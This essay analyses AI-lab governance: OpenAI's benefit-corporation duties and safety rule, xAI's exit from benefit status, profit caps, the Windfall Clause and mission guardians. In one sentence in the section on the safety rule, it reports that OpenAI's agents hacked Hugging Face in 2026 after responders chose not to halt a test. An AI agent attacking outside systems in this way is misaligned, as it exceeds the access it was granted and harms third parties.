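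A shareholder who wants to sue also needs evidence. Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. But the board chooses the report's objectives and standards, and it doesn't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it. A lab could measure its benefit to humanity by how many people use its products, and more sales would then count as more benefit. OpenAI has agreed with California to publish a report every year.

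### OpenAI's rule for safety and security

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation departs from the balancing test on safety and security issues. On these issues, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made this rule a condition of letting the restructuring go ahead.

Suppose holding back a model for six months would cost OpenAI $5 billion. Directors could weigh that loss against the danger of releasing the model under the balancing test, but under the mission-only rule they must ignore the loss to shareholders, even if it is very large and the danger is modest.

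The rule's wording doesn't clearly forbid one financial argument for an early release. A director could say, much as OpenAI's leaders do about fundraising, that the $5 billion would pay for safety research that the mission requires.

Before the restructuring, the mission came ahead of profit in all of OpenAI's decisions, according to Not For Private Gain. The 2025 rule kept that priority only for safety and security. Prices, dividends and most contracts now come under the balancing test unless they raise a safety or security issue.

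But the mission that AGI should benefit *all of humanity* is partly about distribution. If the board is deciding how to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it might offer the model to everyone, with strict filters, or only to large companies that pass a background check. Because this is a safety decision, the directors should count the loss to the people a restricted release would shut out, but they can't count the higher fees that large companies would pay. The law therefore protects distribution most strongly in decisions that are mainly about safety.

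The mission-only rule binds directors, but employees make most safety decisions, and a strict duty on directors has little effect on decisions that never reach them. Before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a test on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The group could not establish whether the Foundation's safety committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack.

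### What counts as "safety and security"

Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly described how it interprets the phrase. The contract that gives the Foundation's committee its approval rights was also unpublished, as was a 2024 board document that sets out the committee's authority.

The California Attorney General's agreement offers some guidance. It gives the committee oversight of safety and security practices in "model development and deployment", and it applies the mission-only rule to everything the committee's members do in that role. This is a little circular, because an issue counts as a safety issue if the safety committee properly acts on it. The committee may be able to bring borderline matters under the rule by taking them up, but the agreement doesn't specify what happens when the committee leaves a matter alone.

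On a narrow reading, the phrase covers accidents, misuse, cyberattacks and the theft of models. A wide reading also covers dangers to society as a whole, such as one government or company gaining overwhelming power through AI. The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary language of model testing, but the wide one better fits a mission about all of humanity. Four hypothetical decisions show how much the choice of reading matters. Anthropic's directors would make all four under the balancing test, and those of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX would do so under the duties of an ordinary company.

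If OpenAI doubled the price of its cheapest plan and ten million people in poorer countries canceled, the price rise would almost certainly be a balancing decision. The directors may consider those users, but they may also decide that the extra revenue matters more. Even a wide reading of "safety" would be hard to extend to ordinary unaffordability. But if OpenAI offered its safeguards for teenagers only on an expensive plan, the price would determine who gets protection. That decision would concern safety directly, and the directors could not defend it on the grounds of revenue.

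**An exclusive license to one government or firm.** A government might offer OpenAI $10 billion to be the only customer for a model that finds security flaws in software. Even on the narrow reading, security covers whether that government can protect the model from theft and what it may use the model for. It is less clear whether exclusivity is a security question. If OpenAI excludes other customers because the model is dangerous, the mission-only rule applies and the $10 billion is irrelevant. If it excludes them because exclusivity earns a higher price, the balancing test probably applies, unless "safety" includes the danger of giving one government such an advantage.

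The directors could thus describe the same contract as a precaution or as a sale, and outsiders would rarely see enough to tell which it was. OpenAI's actual contract with the Pentagon raises a similar problem, and Not For Private Gain asked the company to reveal whether the safety committee had reviewed that contract. A license broad enough to amount to a sale of material assets would probably also need the Foundation's written approval, whatever the directors called it.

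If OpenAI paid a special dividend of $20 billion, the Foundation would receive about $4.4 billion for its estimated 22% stake, and other shareholders would receive the remaining $15.6 billion. The balancing test would govern the payment. The directors could even present it as good for the mission, since the Foundation could spend its share on health research.

But suppose OpenAI had planned to spend $3 billion of the money on protecting its models from theft. Cutting that budget would be a security decision, so the directors could not justify it by the shareholders' wish for cash. The board should first decide what security requires under the mission-only rule, then decide under the balancing test how much of the rest to pay out. The published terms don't require it to follow that order. If it approved the dividend first, it could later treat the smaller security budget as fixed.

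If OpenAI refused to let competing labs use its best model because they would build better products with it, that would be a commercial decision, so the balancing test would apply, and competition law might too. If it refused because a particular rival had poor security and might leak the model, the mission-only rule would apply.

The mission may also give directors a reason to help a rival. OpenAI promises in its Charter, a statement of principles separate from the certificate of incorporation, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. The company made that promise because it feared a race that would leave no time for precautions, so the promise looks like a safety matter. Delaware News (2025) lists use of the Charter's principles among the commitments the state's attorney general secured. However, Not For Private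 Gain argues that the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally, and it isn't there.

In all four cases, a board that wanted to put the mission first could do so, because either the rule required it or the balancing test allowed it. The meaning of "safety and security" matters when a board does not want to put the mission first.

### How xAI left the form

A duty to consider the public is also worth less if a company can easily drop it. Elon Musk's xAI dropped its duty within about a year.

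xAI began as an ordinary Nevada corporation. It filed its first articles of incorporation on March 9, 2023, according to the state's business portal, SilverFlume (2023). It then became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) dates this change to April 2023, but Peterson's *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* cites a filing from late November that shows the new status. Either the April date is wrong or the November filing repeated an earlier change.

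xAI adopted the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This wording comes almost verbatim from the definition of general public benefit in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* (2026). It is not specific to AI companies, and it gave directors no guidance about who should gain from AI.

In May 2024 xAI amended its articles again and ended its benefit status, without drawing attention to the change. Future of Life Institute reports that xAI kept describing itself as a Nevada benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI, most recently in May 2025. LASST, a legal advocacy group that helped organize Not For Private Gain, found the change in xAI's corporate filings, and the news became public in August 2025.

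Nevada's formal rules for leaving are fairly strict. Holders of at least two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares must approve, including classes that normally have no vote, but no one outside the company has to consent. If xAI followed these rules, a large majority of its investors agreed to drop the commitment.

When xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation, the clearest loss to the public was information, because a company with that status must publish a yearly report on its website and assess itself against a standard set by an independent body. Any other loss is harder to identify. Directors of these companies, like those in Delaware, must consider various interests but don't generally have to give any of them priority, and they owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. xAI's exit is therefore good evidence that the form is easy to leave, but only weak evidence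 that the company behaved differently afterward. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, Musk agreed at a 2026 trial that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk", including at xAI.

Delaware's rules on leaving the PBC form are now looser than Nevada's. An appendix to a guide hosted by AALS (2021), the association of American law schools, covers when section 363 of Delaware's PBC statute required a two-thirds vote. The current section has no such requirement, so a Delaware PBC can normally leave the form the way it makes any other change to its certificate, with the approval of its board and a simple majority of the shareholders' votes.

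Anthropic's founders could probably supply that majority through the Founder LLC, unless the company's certificate sets a higher bar. They would still need approval from the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its members. OpenAI's mission is better protected. The company can't change the public benefit article of its certificate without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change in the mission.

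## Limits on investors' returns

A board that can share a company's gains can usually choose to keep them for shareholders instead. A company can take that choice away from later boards by fixing in advance how much its investors may receive. OpenAI did this in 2019 with a profit cap, which limited investors' returns and directed anything above the limit to a public purpose. It dropped the cap in October 2025.

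### How the 2019 cap worked

OpenAI moved its work into a new company that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to staff. It capped the returns of its first investors, including Khosla Ventures and entrepreneur Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, at 100 times what they put in (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. Employees' stakes had caps too.

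The well-known 100-fold limit applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated each later investor's cap separately and expected the multiples to fall as the company made progress. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

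Fortune (2023) saw documents for a deal that would bring Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI to $13 billion and let it make up to $92 billion in profit. According to a second Fortune report (2023), Microsoft would share in OpenAI's profits until it had received $105 billion, the sum of those two figures and about eight times its investment. Venture capitalists buying employees' shares at the time could make up to $150 billion.

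The documents also set an order of payment. A group called "first close partners", possibly the earliest investors, would get their original money back first. Microsoft would then receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, which would take about $17.3 billion of profit. OpenAI expected to lose more than $500 million in 2022. The nonprofit reportedly had a stake of about 2%, but its claim to the surplus came last. Microsoft and the venture capitalists could together take about $255 billion before they reached their limits, and the first-round investors and other staff also had claims.

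OpenAI also tried to keep self-interest out of decisions about payouts. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on payments to investors and employees.

### How tight the cap was

In July 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to emails that GeekWire found in court filings. She expected Microsoft to earn far more by selling cloud computing to OpenAI than it could from the capped investment.

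Her second point shows a gap in any limit of this kind. The cap covered what Microsoft received as an investor but not what it earned as a supplier. OpenAI has since committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. It also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, and the two companies agreed in 2026 to limit those payments to $38 billion in total, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). That newer limit protects OpenAI's shareholders, and money above it reaches the public only through the Foundation's own shares.

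OpenAI may also have agreed to loosen the original cap. *The Economist* and *The Information* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. If the increases compounded, a 20-fold cap would become 124-fold after ten years and 308-fold after fifteen. Investors would then reach their limit only if OpenAI grew very fast for a long time.

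By 2023, the cap no longer looked absurdly high. Microsoft's planning documents from early that year set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), the same amount that Fortune had reported as the maximum. OpenAI's largest investor was planning to reach the cap, even though OpenAI's paperwork had advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", as Fried and Reiter recount.

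### Ordinary shares and a warrant

Since October 2025, all of OpenAI's owners have held the same kind of stock, with no limit on what it can earn. The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held 27%, which OpenAI says would have been 32.5% without its recent funding rounds. The 27% was worth about $135 billion, about $30 billion more than the most Microsoft could have received under the reported cap.

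Microsoft also had a say in the change. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, major decisions needed the approval of investors who had supplied most of the money, and Microsoft had supplied 85%. A Microsoft executive testified that the company's approval rights covered the restructuring. Investors and employees stood to gain from removing their own caps, so protecting the surplus fell to the nonprofit's board and the state attorneys general who supervised it.

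The Foundation's warrant gives it the right to buy more shares at a set price, but only if the share price rises tenfold. According to OpenAI, the further the share price is above the set price after 15 years, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI has not published the set price or the number of shares.

The test uses the share price rather than the value of the whole company. If OpenAI doubled its number of shares, the company could become ten times as valuable while each share rose only fivefold, and the warrant would pay nothing. OpenAI's description also puts the measurement at the end of the 15 years, so if the price passed the mark in 2032 but fell back below it by 2040, the Foundation would apparently get nothing.

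OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so a tenfold rise in its share price would make it worth $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. *The Information* reported that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at that valuation, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. That is hard to reconcile with a purchase price of ten times the 2025 level, because a right to buy shares at their current price is worth nothing when it is used. Either the purchase price is lower than the share price that triggers the right, or the report was imprecise.

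The number of shares a warrant covers limits how large the Foundation's stake can become. Suppose OpenAI has 100 shares, the Foundation owns 26, and a hypothetical warrant covers 20 new ones at ten times the 2025 price. If the price rises a hundredfold, the Foundation can give up 2 of the 20 shares to pay for the other 18, leaving it with 44 shares out of 118, or 37%. However high the price climbs, its stake can't exceed 46 out of 120, or 38%. Under the old cap, the nonprofit's fraction would have kept rising toward 100%.

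OpenAI's share price could plausibly reach the trigger. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported new funding at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. If OpenAI issued few shares beyond those it sold early in the year, its share price had roughly doubled since October 2025. It would now need to rise by just under 12% a year to reach the tenfold mark in October 2040.

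Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation, which can halt a model's release, a reason to favor speed when caution would be better for the public. If the warrant's value depends only on the 2040 price, a six-month delay in 2027 should affect it little, but a delay in 2039 could affect it a great deal.

Outsiders may learn the terms before then. OpenAI has confidentially filed a draft prospectus, as Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* reported. It must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. If Altman keeps to his timetable, the marketing won't start before 2027.

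### What the nonprofit gave up

In a simplified comparison, investors put in $10 billion and their returns are capped at 20 times that amount, or $200 billion. Total value means everything the company ever pays to its owners. The nonprofit gets either what is left of it after the investors are paid or a flat 26%. The comparison leaves out the warrant, the timing of payments and dilution from new shares.

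| Total value | Nonprofit under the cap | Its share under the cap | Nonprofit with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 trillion | 0 | 0% | $0.026 trillion |
| $0.27 trillion | $0.07 trillion | 26% | $0.07 trillion |
| $0.5 trillion | $0.3 trillion | 60% | $0.13 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4.8 trillion | 96% | $1.3 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $49.8 trillion | 99.6% | $13 trillion |

The cap and the stake pay the nonprofit the same amount when total value is *C* / (1 − *s*), where *C* is the most that investors can take under the cap and *s* is the size of the nonprofit's stake. Here that is $200 billion divided by 0.74, or about $270 billion. Below that figure the stake pays more, and below $200 billion the cap leaves the nonprofit with nothing. Above $270 billion the cap pays more, and a nonprofit that holds the stake instead gives up nearly three-quarters of every additional dollar.

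The change therefore gave up most of the nonprofit's gains in extreme outcomes in exchange for a surer and earlier share. Whether that was a good trade depends on how likely those outcomes are. Suppose OpenAI will end up worth either $100 billion or $5 trillion. The cap gives the nonprofit more on average than the stake if the chance of the larger figure is above about 0.7%. OpenAI's leaders have often talked as if the chance were much higher. A charity might still prefer the stake, since its first $26 billion could do more good per dollar than its four-trillionth dollar, but it would have to be extremely cautious to do so if the chance of the larger figure were, say, one in five.

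The simple version overstates the cap's benefit to the nonprofit, because OpenAI needed much more than $10 billion. If the investors who put in $122 billion in March 2026 had accepted a fivefold cap, they would have had a claim to $610 billion ahead of the nonprofit, and the break-even point would have risen to about $1.1 trillion. The reported 20% yearly increase in the cap would have mattered even more. After 15 years, it would have let the original investors take $3.1 trillion instead of $200 billion, and the cap would have paid the nonprofit more only if OpenAI's total value was above $4.2 trillion.

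Even so, the nonprofit does much better under the cap at the highest values in the table. After 15 years of increases in the cap, it would still get about $47 trillion out of $50 trillion. Obsolete used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that under the old terms, but would get more than $8 trillion with a 27% stake. Such forecasts are very speculative, but the cap was designed for these outcomes.

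Critics argued that the nonprofit had sold its claim too cheaply. Zvi wrote in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits, along with valuable control rights. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. OpenAI answered that the 26% stake came with the warrant. Without the warrant's terms or the details of the old caps, nobody outside the negotiations can say how much the nonprofit received for what it gave up.

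### OpenAI's case for ordinary shares

In a May 2025 letter to employees, published by OpenAI (2025), Altman argued that making AI available to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. He also said that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors.

The second argument has some merit. A cap redirects enormous profits, which a company with several close rivals is less likely to make. Those rivals can also offer investors uncapped returns. But Obsolete argued that if OpenAI was unlikely to reach the cap, investors had little reason to want it removed. Their insistence on removing it suggests that they thought very large profits were possible.

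Investors can, however, care a lot about a limit that will probably never take effect, because it can remove most of an investment's expected value. If an investor sees a 5% chance that her stake will become worth 200 times what she paid, that chance alone is worth ten times what she paid, but a 20-fold cap reduces its value to the amount she paid.

Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made new funding conditional on OpenAI ending its capped structure. SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion once the change was going through. This is fairly strong evidence against the earlier argument by Luigi Zingales, one of the economists behind the idea of amoral drift, that a 100-fold cap did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI needed to remove the cap altogether, since the company might have raised enough with a higher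 cap or by exempting only new investors.

The money would have to greatly increase OpenAI's value for the nonprofit to end up with more. In the simplified example, a capped OpenAI worth $5 trillion pays the nonprofit $4.8 trillion. A 26% stake would match that only if OpenAI were worth $18.5 trillion, or 3.7 times as much. That seems implausible unless the capped company would have run out of money and failed. If it would have, the stake was clearly better, so OpenAI's case depends mostly on how likely that failure was.

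Timing is a better argument for the change. Taylor described the Foundation's shares as a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Under the cap, the nonprofit might have waited decades for investors to take their share, and spent its money only after most of the disruption from AI had happened. The Foundation can sell ordinary shares or borrow against them much sooner, though it may not spend the money quickly. In May 2026 OpenAI's lawyer told a jury that the Foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

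Ordinary shares also remove an incentive created by the cap, which can give the nonprofit in charge of safety a financial reason to take large risks. Suppose the capped company in the example is worth $300 billion, with $200 billion belonging to investors and $100 billion to the nonprofit. Managers propose a gamble with an even chance of doubling the company's value or destroying it. The investors can't receive more than $200 billion if it works, so their average payoff falls to $100 billion. The nonprofit would get $400 billion, so its average payoff rises to $200 billion. With ordinary shares, neither side would gain on average.

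### The Windfall Clause

A company can also promise to give away part of its profits without capping individual investors' returns. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, proposes a binding promise to give away a rising share of profits once they become extremely large. A company would sign early, while such profits are still unlikely and nobody knows which company will make them.

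The trigger is a company's annual profit as a fraction of the world's total economic output, so it adjusts for growth and inflation. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company makes $3 trillion in profit in a year, or 2.5% of that output. Under illustrative brackets like those the report proposes, the company would owe about $371 billion.

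| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Rate | Owed on a $3 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% | 0 |

That is about 12% of the company's profit. Apple would have owed nothing on the roughly $100 billion a year it was making when Fortune discussed OpenAI's caps in 2023. OpenAI, which expects to burn as much as $115 billion by 2029, would owe nothing for years.

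The legal basis for a windfall clause is the power of American companies to give to charity. Delaware courts have upheld gifts that are reasonable in size, and directors can defend the clause as good for business because it may improve the company's reputation, help it recruit and make governments less hostile. The promise is also cheap when signed, since the company will probably never have to pay. The legal case is weakest on the size of the eventual payment. Delaware courts have used the tax limit on deductible gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a rough guide to what is reasonable, and the payment in the example would exceed it. OpenAI and Anthropic, as PBCs, would have a stronger legal case than Alphabet or Meta.

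The clause also needs somebody who can sue to enforce it. If a company makes the promise to a charity that it controls, the two can later agree to change it. OpenAI's cap ended in roughly this way, when the nonprofit's board gave up the nonprofit's own claim. An independent recipient that shares no directors with the company would be much harder to persuade.

### Objections to the clause

**Avoidance.** A company could shift its profits to a subsidiary or parent that hasn't signed the clause. The clause can address this by covering the whole corporate group and relying on audited accounts. It is harder to stop a company from lowering its reported profits by spending more. In the 20% bracket, an extra $100 billion of research spending or staff bonuses would reduce the payment by $20 billion. Payments to suppliers are another gap, as Hood's email suggests. If a lab that has signed pays most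 of its revenue to a cloud company that hasn't, the windfall ends up with the cloud company.

Competition is the more serious objection, because investors may prefer a rival that hasn't promised to give away any of its profits. The usual reply is that the clause costs nothing until a company is making more money than almost any company in history, and very little until long after that. This reply was more convincing in 2020, before SoftBank objected to a distant limit on its returns and several AI companies reached valuations above $1 trillion. Still, a clause that takes 12% of a $3 trillion profit is far less restrictive than a cap that takes nearly everything above a fixed amount.

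If all the leading companies signed together, none would lose ground to the others. Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack examined the incentives in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), using a mathematical model of companies racing to build very powerful AI. In the model, companies benefit from signing under a wide range of conditions, and they sign more often when the race is more dangerous. The intuition is that a smaller prize for winning makes cutting corners less tempting. The result depends on companies believing that their rivals will keep the promise, but a company under pressure might break it.

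A company that gave away $371 billion a year to causes of its choice would have more influence than most governments. It might favor charities that buy its products or countries whose regulators it wants to please. The company could instead pay the money to an independent trust with published rules and recipients all over the world, but then the trustees would choose the causes, and someone would still have to decide who appoints the trustees.

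No frontier lab appears to have signed a windfall clause. Later proposals have focused on who would receive the money and on contributions that start sooner. The Windfall Trust, which began at the Future of Life Institute, aims to build a worldwide safety net for people who lose their incomes to AI. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and those shares have value long before the company makes a windfall.

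Promises of shares would also pay more than the clause in most cases. If a company paid out all its profits, a fund with 5% of its stock would receive more than the example clause would pay unless annual profits exceeded about $1.5 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, now about 22%, would bring in more than the clause unless OpenAI's annual profits exceeded about $13.7 trillion, which is more than 11% of world output.

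## Guardians who can overrule investors

OpenAI's profit cap ended because the nonprofit directors who could have kept it agreed to remove it. A promise to share the gains from AI lasts only as long as someone with the power to block its removal is willing to use that power. Its survival therefore depends on who holds that power and whom they answer to.

Fried and Reiter study mission guardians, who can overrule investors and choose their own successors. Investors have no say in choosing them. Shareholders can vote out an ordinary director, but mission guardians answer only to each other. Mark Zuckerberg has many votes at Meta but is not a mission guardian, because he owns a large stake and bears part of any loss he causes.

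### Too little or too much

Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, because investors, staff and founders wear them down until profit comes first. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen. But they argue that guardians may also do too much, imposing heavy losses on investors and setting back their own mission at the same time. They call this outcome "double trouble". Their argument has roughly five steps:

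1. A mission such as benefiting humanity is open-ended, so nobody can write a contract that rewards guardians for advancing it.
2. Investors can't remove the guardians, so they can't correct them either.
3. What the guardians do therefore depends on their own judgment. Over decades, new people will take over and face issues that nobody foresaw.
4. Guardians rarely control everything the company needs, so the people they hurt can hit back by withdrawing money, labor or cooperation.
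5. Sooner or later, then, guardians may take a stand that costs investors a great deal and leaves the mission worse off than if they had done nothing.

The argument depends on the step about retaliation, which Fried and Reiter leave implicit in the cases they describe. They acknowledge that a guardian who costs investors billions and gets her way has arguably done her job, and object instead to guardians who cause such losses and still fail to get their way.

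They recommend a "kill switch" rule that lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians, as Anthropic's investors can. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

### Ben & Jerry's

The risk is named after Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded in Vermont in 1978. They became known for mixing business with progressive causes. By 1999 the company's shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it.

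To close the deal, Unilever agreed to a board it could not control. Unilever filled two of the 11 seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors elected their own successors, and one could be removed only by a majority of them. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. The independent directors oversaw the social mission and the brand, and they could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged would damage the brand's integrity.

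For about 20 years the two sides kept their quarrels private. The directors say that in 2008 they talked Unilever out of closing a plant in Vermont, which would have devastated the local economy. If so, the directors were doing roughly what Cohen and Greenfield would have wanted.

In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board, led by its chair, Anuradha Mittal, decided not to renew the license of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The directors objected to its sale in the West Bank. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law did not let Zinger refuse to sell there while selling elsewhere in Israel. The chief executive added a line to the public announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not agreed to that line and told NBC so.

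Supporters of Israel organized counterboycotts, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger, whose license the directors had set out to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, so he can now sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank for as long as he likes.

They sued Unilever the next month, settled in December 2022, and sued again in November 2024. Meanwhile, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and completed the split in December 2025. Magnum then imposed a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which forced out Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. In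 early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

### What three companies can show

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. In two of them, investors could not remove the guardians, and both companies had a crisis. OpenAI's crisis was the failed attempt to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, after which several researchers known for their concern about safety left.

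Both arrangements failed, but two cases are a very small sample. If each had only a one in four chance of ever breaking down, both would still fail about 6% of the time, and if the chance were one in two, both would fail a quarter of the time. The record makes a very low risk unlikely, but it is consistent with both an even chance of failure and a near certainty. Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before its crisis, which is longer than any of today's leading AI startups has existed.

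The damage to investors is hard to measure too. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, while Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the news report Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, after a separate debacle involving the drugmaker GSK and after the arrival of an activist investor who had urged him to end the boycott. The dispute surely cost Unilever something, but nobody has shown that it cost as much as these figures suggest.

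The evidence for the other half of "double trouble" is stronger at Ben & Jerry's than at OpenAI. Zinger's position plainly improved. Ben & Jerry's directors did win some concessions, including Unilever's promise to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or almond farmers, though they later accused Unilever of breaking it. At OpenAI, the researchers who left might have gone anyway. Fried and Reiter also concede that it is unclear whether the directors fired Altman over safety.

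Guardians' successes are also harder to see than their failures, because a plant that stays open or a model that comes out a month late rarely makes the news. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused either crisis, and they are probably right. But such directors might also never have turned down a profitable deal for the sake of the mission. Learning whether the public is better off with guardians would require comparing the two kinds of directors across all their decisions. Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society.

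Another possible explanation for both disputes is that the guardians had strong legal rights but too little practical power to enforce them. Ben & Jerry's directors could refuse a license, but Unilever controlled the chief executive, the website and the money. OpenAI's directors could fire Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. A kill switch would have ended both disputes sooner in the investors' favor, but it wouldn't have helped a guardian who was right.

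Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both lived through OpenAI's crisis, seem to have decided against guardians. According to Gioino, both went on to start AI companies without them. Their choices are better evidence of what founders and their investors want than of what protects the public, but they support Fried and Reiter's prediction that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove.

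### When guardians want profits

Guardians and investors can coexist without conflict when they want the same thing. A charitable trust controls the American chocolate maker Hershey, with about 80% of the shareholder votes. The trustees choose their own successors, as guardians do, but their duty is to fund a school and its students. They would fail the school if they let Hershey's directors sacrifice profits to some other cause.

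Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, is similar. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the company's directors. One of the foundation's four objectives is to give the company a stable basis for its work. The other three, which the company's profits can fund, are to support medical research, research hospital activities in diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social purposes.

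Fried and Reiter discuss these two companies to warn OpenAI's investors against taking comfort from them. The OpenAI Foundation must ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which may mean giving up profitable projects. The contrast is fair for disputes about safety but less convincing for disputes about who gets the money.

| Controlling body | Its purpose | How higher company profits affect that purpose |
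|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Protect the social mission and the brand | Little direct effect |
| Hershey Trust | Support a school and its students | More money for the school |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Keep the company stable; fund research and humanitarian work | More money for grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | More money for grants, but some of it may come from the people AI is supposed to benefit |

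Suppose OpenAI raises its prices and earns an extra $1 billion from its users. With its estimated 22% stake, the Foundation gains about $220 million, and the other shareholders gain about $780 million. A sincere guardian might still approve. She would compare the good that $220 million in grants could do with the good that $1 billion would have done if users had kept it. If a dollar of grants does more than about four and a half times as much good as a dollar left with a user, the price rise serves the mission as she sees it. In general, if a foundation has a stake *s*, its grants have to do more than 1/*s* times as much good per dollar.

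That is not a high bar if the users are well-paid professionals and the grants pay to treat neglected diseases, but it is much harder to meet if the users are teachers in Malawi. The bar also rises when the higher price drives people away, because they lose the product and OpenAI earns nothing from them. Even so, a guardian could sincerely support a policy that gives more than three-quarters of the gain to other shareholders, because she can't increase the Foundation's grants this way without enriching those shareholders too.

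Novo Nordisk's patients are in a similar position. High drug prices help fund research grants, but a patient who can't afford the drug may not benefit from the research until years later, if at all.

The comparison also assumes that the Foundation spends what it gains. Money it holds for 20 years would have to do a great deal of good when spent to justify the delay. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, according to CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion*. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that this was less than 1% of its wealth, whereas a private foundation would have to pay out about 5%.

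In a footnote, Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the Foundation's directors will have more to give to causes they favor if OpenAI earns more. They later give this as one reason to doubt that the current guardians will cause another crisis soon. The point deserves more weight than they give it. On safety, OpenAI's guardians may have to choose between the mission and profit, as Ben & Jerry's directors thought they had to. On prices and dividends, their situation is closer to Hershey's, and the greater danger is that they will do too little rather than too much.

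Guardians who control grants also gain influence. In the 2022 settlement, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups that Mittal would choose. It then rejected her choices, and an arbitrator found the first rejection reasonable. The OpenAI Foundation's directors also choose who receives grants, backed by about $200 billion, and they don't need an investor's consent.

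### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

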